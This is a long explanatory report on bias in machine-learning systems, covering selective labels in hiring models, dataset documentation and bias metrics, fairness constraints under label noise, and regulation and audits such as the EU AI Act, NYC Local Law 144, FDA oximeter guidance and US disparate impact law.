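The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but it selected nearly six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. Both models did far better than the recruiters. The study used past applications, so the models could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers had to estimate the results for everyone else. Being hired is also the company's own judgement. Job ratings and promotions for a small number of employees suggested that the models were not sacrificing job performance, but the company had already chosen those employees.

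*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a system that estimates the missing outcomes and accounts for how reliable each estimate is. In partly simulated settings, it did about as well as a system given the true outcomes. Nobody has shown that it would do as well with real applicants.

### Documentation, versions and withdrawal

A datasheet is a questionnaire in which a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, whom it covers, how they collected and labelled it, what it should not be used for, and who maintains it. FHIBE's datasheet names Sony AI as the maintainer, reports that the dataset missed its planned balance between groups, and lists forbidden uses.

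When someone withdraws consent, Sony replaces that person's pictures, releases a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one. The terms of use require them to delete their old copy. Users have to register before downloading, so Sony knows whom to contact. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC only took their datasets down. Of the 27 comparable image datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, seven have been revoked, typically without a stated reason.

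These arrangements have drawbacks. Researchers who delete an old version of a dataset can no longer reproduce results based on it. Sony doesn't monitor how people use the data, so it relies on their honesty. Someone also has to answer emails and replace pictures for years.

Bias-testing software needs upkeep too. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, found 62 free tools for detecting or reducing bias, but developers had changed the code of only 32% of them in the previous year.

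Most datasets have much thinner records than FHIBE. Paullada and colleagues describe a review that found papers based on Twitter data often omitted how researchers had chosen and handled the tweets. Another review found that the makers of face datasets commonly left out how annotators had assigned gender and race. There seems to be no study showing that models built on well-documented datasets are less biased. A developer can learn from documentation that a dataset has few older people in it, but still has to act on that.

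### Putting numbers into a datasheet

Most datasheets are written answers, which are hard to compare. Ceccon and colleagues propose adding a Data Bias Profile, which has three measures.

Three measures can be used to check a dataset for bias. The first is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share. The second is how well a model can predict a person's group from the other features. The third is meant to detect label bias, and is calculated by training a model on the dataset and checking how often it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. Suppose it ranks them correctly 85% of the time within group A and 75% within group B, a difference of 0.10. It also ranks A's positives above B's negatives 90% of the time, but B's positives above A's negatives only 70% of the time, a difference of 0.20. The third measure is the average of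 these two differences, 0.15.

The researchers added one fault at a time to existing datasets. Each measure generally rose in response to its own fault and stayed fairly steady in response to the others, but the label measure hardly moved on the COMPAS data. The profile also helped predict which repairs would work. Removing the feature that revealed the most about group membership greatly reduced the gap between married and unmarried people in the income data, where the profile showed strong clues to marital status. The same repair did almost nothing in employment data, where the clues to race were weaker.

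The profile needs no clean labels, so it is easy to apply, but this limits what it can find. If a model predicts medical spending perfectly, it ranks both groups perfectly and the label measure is zero, no matter how poorly spending reflects need. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the profile can't always distinguish a fault in the data from a real difference between groups, and they have not set thresholds for how much bias is too much. For now, the profile is a prototype for comparing datasets.

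### Correcting the model instead of the data

Many developers leave the data alone and adjust the model until its error rates are equal across groups. This can fail when the labels are wrong, because the error rates are calculated using those same labels.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. A's labels are correct. In B, assessors undervalued a college that many of B's applicants attended, and wrongly marked its 40 qualified graduates as unqualified. A model trained on these labels approves 80 of A's 100 qualified applicants. In B, it approves 48 of the 60 whom the assessors marked as qualified and none of the 40 they mislabeled. The true positive rate in B is therefore 48%, but when calculated from the labels it is 80%, the same as in A, so comparing the two groups' rates would not reveal the gap.

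The result is different if the 40 people the assessors mislabelled were a random selection. The 60 correctly labelled people are then a fair sample of all 100, and a model that finds 80% of them should find about 80% of the rest. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that requiring equal true positive rates during training can recover the best possible model in such cases. The proof assumes, among other things, that both groups have the same true share of positives and that the labels are not too noisy.

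Equalising false positive rates as well can do damage, even when label errors are random. Suppose a model treats both groups alike, approving 80 of the 100 qualified people and 10 of the 100 unqualified people in each. In B, 140 people are labelled unqualified, including the 40 qualified people who were mislabelled. The model approves 42 of the 140 (10 unqualified people and 32 mislabelled ones), so its false positive rate appears to be 30% in B, against 10% in A. To remove this false gap, a developer would have to reject more qualified people in B or approve more unqualified people in A. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) found in simulations that equalising both rates failed to recover the best model when label errors differed between groups.

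*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that forcing equal rates across groups using faulty labels can make a model less accurate for the group whose labels were correct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

McConvey and colleagues tried six corrections on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, under simulated limits like those a software vendor's customer would face. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. In the researchers' setup, two methods used a group's size to determine whether it was disadvantaged, and so favoured groups already doing well. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", because a college's dashboard can show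 the gaps closing while struggling students still go unnoticed. Other colleges may get different results, since the study covered only one college and did not test a real vendor's restrictions.

The little evidence from live systems is not encouraging. British police reduced bias in their face searches by raising the threshold, but soon reversed the change. The hiring vendor pymetrics trained models under a constraint against adverse impact, but adverse impact still occurred in many individual positions.

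## Laws, standards and public testing

Better datasets and labels cost developers money, while most of the benefit goes to people for whom the model would otherwise have worked badly. Public tests, laws and lawsuits can give developers a stronger reason to pay. Their effect depends largely on whether anyone checks what developers do and on what happens to companies that fall short.

### Tests that name companies

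NIST runs ongoing face recognition tests that any developer may enter. It runs each developer's software on photographs the developer has never seen and publishes the results under the developer's name, so buyers can compare products on the same test. A developer that does badly may lose contracts, but it can submit a better version later.

NIST sets no pass mark and can't make anyone take part in its tests. Accuracy has improved greatly since testing began, but nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened without the tests. Large gaps between groups in false matches remained in September 2026. One likely reason is that vendors compete mainly on overall accuracy, and buyers may never look at the results for each group.

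The audits of programs that guess a person's sex offer a better comparison, because the first audit named only three companies. All three released new versions within seven months, and their programs made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women in the follow-up audit. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit left out, made many such errors. This suggests that publicity made a difference but doesn't prove it, because there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, and the named companies could have tuned their software to the auditors' photographs.

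Those auditors could send photographs to the programs and see the answers. Job applicants and hospital patients usually can't send inputs to a model that ranks them and see its answers, so outsiders need either the company's cooperation or a law to test it.

### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The Act's rules on data, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 10*, list what developers of these systems must examine. Most of these duties correspond to a fault that can cause bias.

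| What the developer has to examine | Fault this could reveal |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from, and why someone first collected them | Sampling bias and selective labels |
| How people labelled and cleaned the data | Label bias |
| What the data are supposed to measure | A poor target variable |
| Whether the system's outputs influence its later inputs | Feedback loops |
| Whether the data represent the people the system will be used on | Sampling bias |

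The duty to state what the data measure could be the most useful. Under such a rule, the maker of the US care-management algorithm would have had to write down its assumption that spending reflects a patient's need for care, and an inspector could have asked for evidence.

However, the Act doesn't say how much checking is enough, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that this leaves developers unsure how to comply. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, so it covers wrong labels as well as people missing from the data. Because counting people is easier than finding wrong labels, a developer short of time may check only who is in the data, even though wrong labels did more damage in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments.

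Checking for bias by race, religion, health or sexuality requires data that EU privacy law normally bars companies from using. Article 4a, added by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows companies to use such data when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company has to limit access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Previously only developers of high-risk systems had this permission. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

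These safeguards can make it harder to check for bias. A company that deletes the data after fixing one version may have nothing to test the next version with, even though a gap could return in it. The ban on sharing may also stop an outside auditor from repeating the company's calculations.

The Article 10 duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the official text, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, according to the same text.

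Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A hiring model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 10. It is unclear whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Most developers of standalone systems will assess their own compliance. National authorities can demand documents and impose fines, and under European Union law equality bodies can obtain those documents too. Nobody can yet measure whether these rules reduce bias.

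### What technical standards add

A technical standard turns a general duty into a procedure. For example, it might turn "sufficiently representative" into a required comparison between the dataset and the people who will use the system. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers, so the committees that write these standards decide much of what the law means in practice. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the new start dates should give companies time to obtain the standards.

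Gaps may remain even then. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the convenor of a European working group, noted that the group's standards did not then cover the clause on sensitive data. Lawmakers have since moved that clause to Article 4a.

International bodies have published several relevant standards. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes types of bias and ways to measure them, but companies can't be certified against it because it is a technical report. They can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, not whether its model has equal error rates across groups, so a company could follow its procedures and still train on a poor target variable. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) sets out how to measure performance differences between groups in face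 recognition and other biometric systems.

Companies are not legally required to follow NIST's 2022 report on bias. In it, Schwartz and colleagues divide the sources of bias into systemic, statistical and human, and argue that companies concentrate too much on the statistical ones. They warn that making staff aware of their own biases doesn't control those biases, so putting a person in charge of a model isn't a sufficient safeguard.

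Their report also explains why comparing groups can miss discrimination against disabled people. Suppose a hiring test uses a fast-paced computer game, and disabled applicants pass as often as others. Someone with a hand tremor may still fail because of the controls, even though the job doesn't require those hand movements. US law may require the employer to offer that person another test, whatever the group's pass rate.

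### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by race, by sex and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so poor results don't violate it.

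Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool's score outweighs every other factor, overrules other conclusions or is the only thing considered. Two companies could buy the same software, and one could avoid an audit by saying its recruiters give the score less weight.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Publishing an audit can also be riskier than staying silent. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a poor result could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

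For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Many of the audits reveal little about the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, although the study of four million applications showed that pooling can hide large gaps. If there are too few real applicants, auditors can use test data instead. In some cases they used random computer-generated scores for imaginary people, which can't show how the tool treats real ones.

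Missing data are an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question:

lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

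Suppose an audit lists 100 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 45, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants gave no race and all of them were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 30% (45 ÷ 150, if none of the 50 were selected) to 63% (95 ÷ 150, if all were). The ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers gave each group only its proportional share of the unknown applicants.

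Auditors of tools that give scores compare the share of each group above the median score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 from one group and 5 from the other. The ratio in the audit is 1.00, meaning equal shares, while the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

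*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how they gain access to a tool and what evidence they collect. One auditing firm in Gerchick and colleagues' collection passed tools even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones. It also reports that the agency had received two complaints in two years, and that only 3 of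 12 test calls to the city reached the right place.

Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that problems are rare. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

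The law has produced some public evidence where there was none before, but researchers can't tell from it whether hiring has become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws create a central public archive and stop employers from replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. An archive would at least let researchers see whether a gap closes or comes back. It wouldn't help with employers that never publish an audit, so a regulator also needs the power to ask employers what software they use.

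### Testing pulse oximeters

Medical regulators can set conditions before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews pulse oximeters intended for medical use, which can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Its 2013 guidance suggested testing at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger.

That guidance judged accuracy mainly by one figure for everybody, the root mean square error, which had to be no more than 3 percentage points for common finger-clip devices. Suppose a device is off by 1 point in eight people with lighter skin and reads 4 points too high in two people with darker skin. Its overall error is

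√((8 × 1² + 2 × 4²) ÷ 10) = 2 points

The device passes comfortably, although its error in darker-skinned patients is large enough to hide dangerously low oxygen.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that recommends testing pulse oximeters on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter (about 38 people) from each of three ranges of skin tone. It also asks manufacturers to compare errors across the three ranges. If a device's error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average error measured in 38 people is uncertain by about half a point either way, compared with about 2 points for an average from two people.

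The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters is well targeted because it calls for testing for the known fault before a device is sold. But FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the draft doesn't cover oximeters sold for general wellness or sport. It also doesn't remove older devices from hospitals. Their readings will stay in the medical records that developers use to train models, so the fault could still affect models after the devices are gone.

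### The dispute over disparate impact

In the United States, the main legal tool against unintended bias is disparate impact liability, which doesn't require proof of intent. The federal government has largely stopped using it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to start repealing regulations based on disparate impact (Executive Order 14281). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, moved to close its pending disparate impact cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

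An executive order can't repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could join a nationwide case alleging that a company's screening software discriminated by age. Legal protection is weaker against race discrimination by federally funded bodies, which include most hospitals and universities. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't sue those bodies for disparate impact under the relevant civil rights law, so that protection depends on government enforcement.

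Supporters of disparate impact liability argue that if the law required proof of intent, companies would not be liable for most biased models. The care-management algorithm predicted cost accurately without using race, and nothing suggests that its makers wanted to harm Black patients. Liability for effects gives a company a reason to look for such faults and to check whether another model would serve its purpose with less disparity.

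Opponents, including the Trump administration, reply that groups can differ for reasons an employer didn't cause, and that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to choose people by race to make their figures look even. New Haven, Connecticut, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough, and said it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted, most of them White.

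Liability for unequal outcomes does put pressure on companies to use quotas, but the risk depends on how they close the gap between groups. Setting a lower cut-off for one race treats individuals differently because of their race, whereas predicting illness instead of medical cost avoids this and also narrowed the gap in the care-management study. The law also lets employers keep requirements that the job needs. Ending the liability would remove the pressure to use quotas, but it would also remove a reason to look for better prediction targets.

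Schwartz and colleagues reported in 2022 that federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a gap in selection rates has to be large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. With 500,000 applicants in each group, the gap between selection rates of 50.0% and 49.8% would be statistically significant, but few people would call a selection tool biased on that evidence.

### Britain's planned watchdog

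British police leaders were free to reverse their own fix for biased face searches. In November 2026, the government announced plans for an independent watchdog over police use of facial recognition and similar technology. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), new laws would require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The watchdog would help develop a code of practice and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

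That would be a stronger power than NIST or New York's auditors have, but it is only a plan. The announcement doesn't say how large a gap would be acceptable, or whether tests would have to use the threshold that police choose. Without a rule on thresholds, an algorithm could pass at a strict threshold and go into use at a looser one that gives many more false matches. The Home Office says forces can start using its new algorithm for searching stored photographs in 2027.

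### Public data and outside scrutiny

Longer-run proposals would change who controls data and who can inspect a model. Several already exist on a limited scale.

| Proposal | Already operating | Not yet in place |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded datasets | Health collections such as All of Us in the United States | A comparable public supply of data for hiring, lending and speech |
| Data trusts | Community control of some language recordings | Trusts that control large general training sets |
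| Access for independent researchers | EU rules for very large online platforms | A similar right to inspect hiring or medical models |
| Incident registers | Voluntary databases built mostly from news reports | A register that reliably captures gaps between groups |

Public funding can pay for recruitment that no single company would find worthwhile. All of Us, a US government health research programme, set out to recruit people from groups that medical research had neglected. In 2024 it reported on the genomes of about 245,000 participants, 77% of whom came from those groups. But funding alone doesn't guarantee a representative sample. UK Biobank, another large health study, invited more than nine million people, but only about 5% joined, and they were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the population as a whole.

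A data trust would put trustees in charge of people's data, with a duty to act in those people's interests. The trustees could refuse a harmful use or require a developer to correct a fault. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, works in a similar way, though it isn't a trust in the strict legal sense. It collected about 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It limits what others can do with the recordings. Such control may persuade people to contribute who would distrust a large company. It can also keep their speech out of widely used products, which may then continue to serve them badly.

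Independent researchers need access to company data because a company's own audit can leave out awkward results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data from those platforms to study certain risks. That right doesn't cover hiring vendors or hospital suppliers, so researchers studying them still depend on the companies' goodwill or on leaked and published records.

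Incident databases work best for harms that someone notices. A wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match makes the news, so a database can record it. But a rejected applicant can't tell from one rejection that a tool selects 40% of her group and 60% of another, so no incident gets reported. A register of the systems in use would give auditors a place to start. New York City publishes one for its own agencies, but City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on those agencies to declare their tools.

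In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) propose a more ambitious change, which is to give people several routes to a job, a home or an education, with different organisations judging different qualities. No government has adopted this as a general policy. The proposal is meant to address bottlenecks, which are decisions that many people have to get past to reach these opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many opportunities and is hard to get around. Even an accurate and well-justified test can be too severe if everyone has to pass it, because it closes off other ways to succeed.

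Buying from more vendors would limit the damage from any one faulty model, but it wouldn't be enough. If ten vendors all train their models to find people who resemble current staff, an applicant could be rejected by all ten for the same reason.
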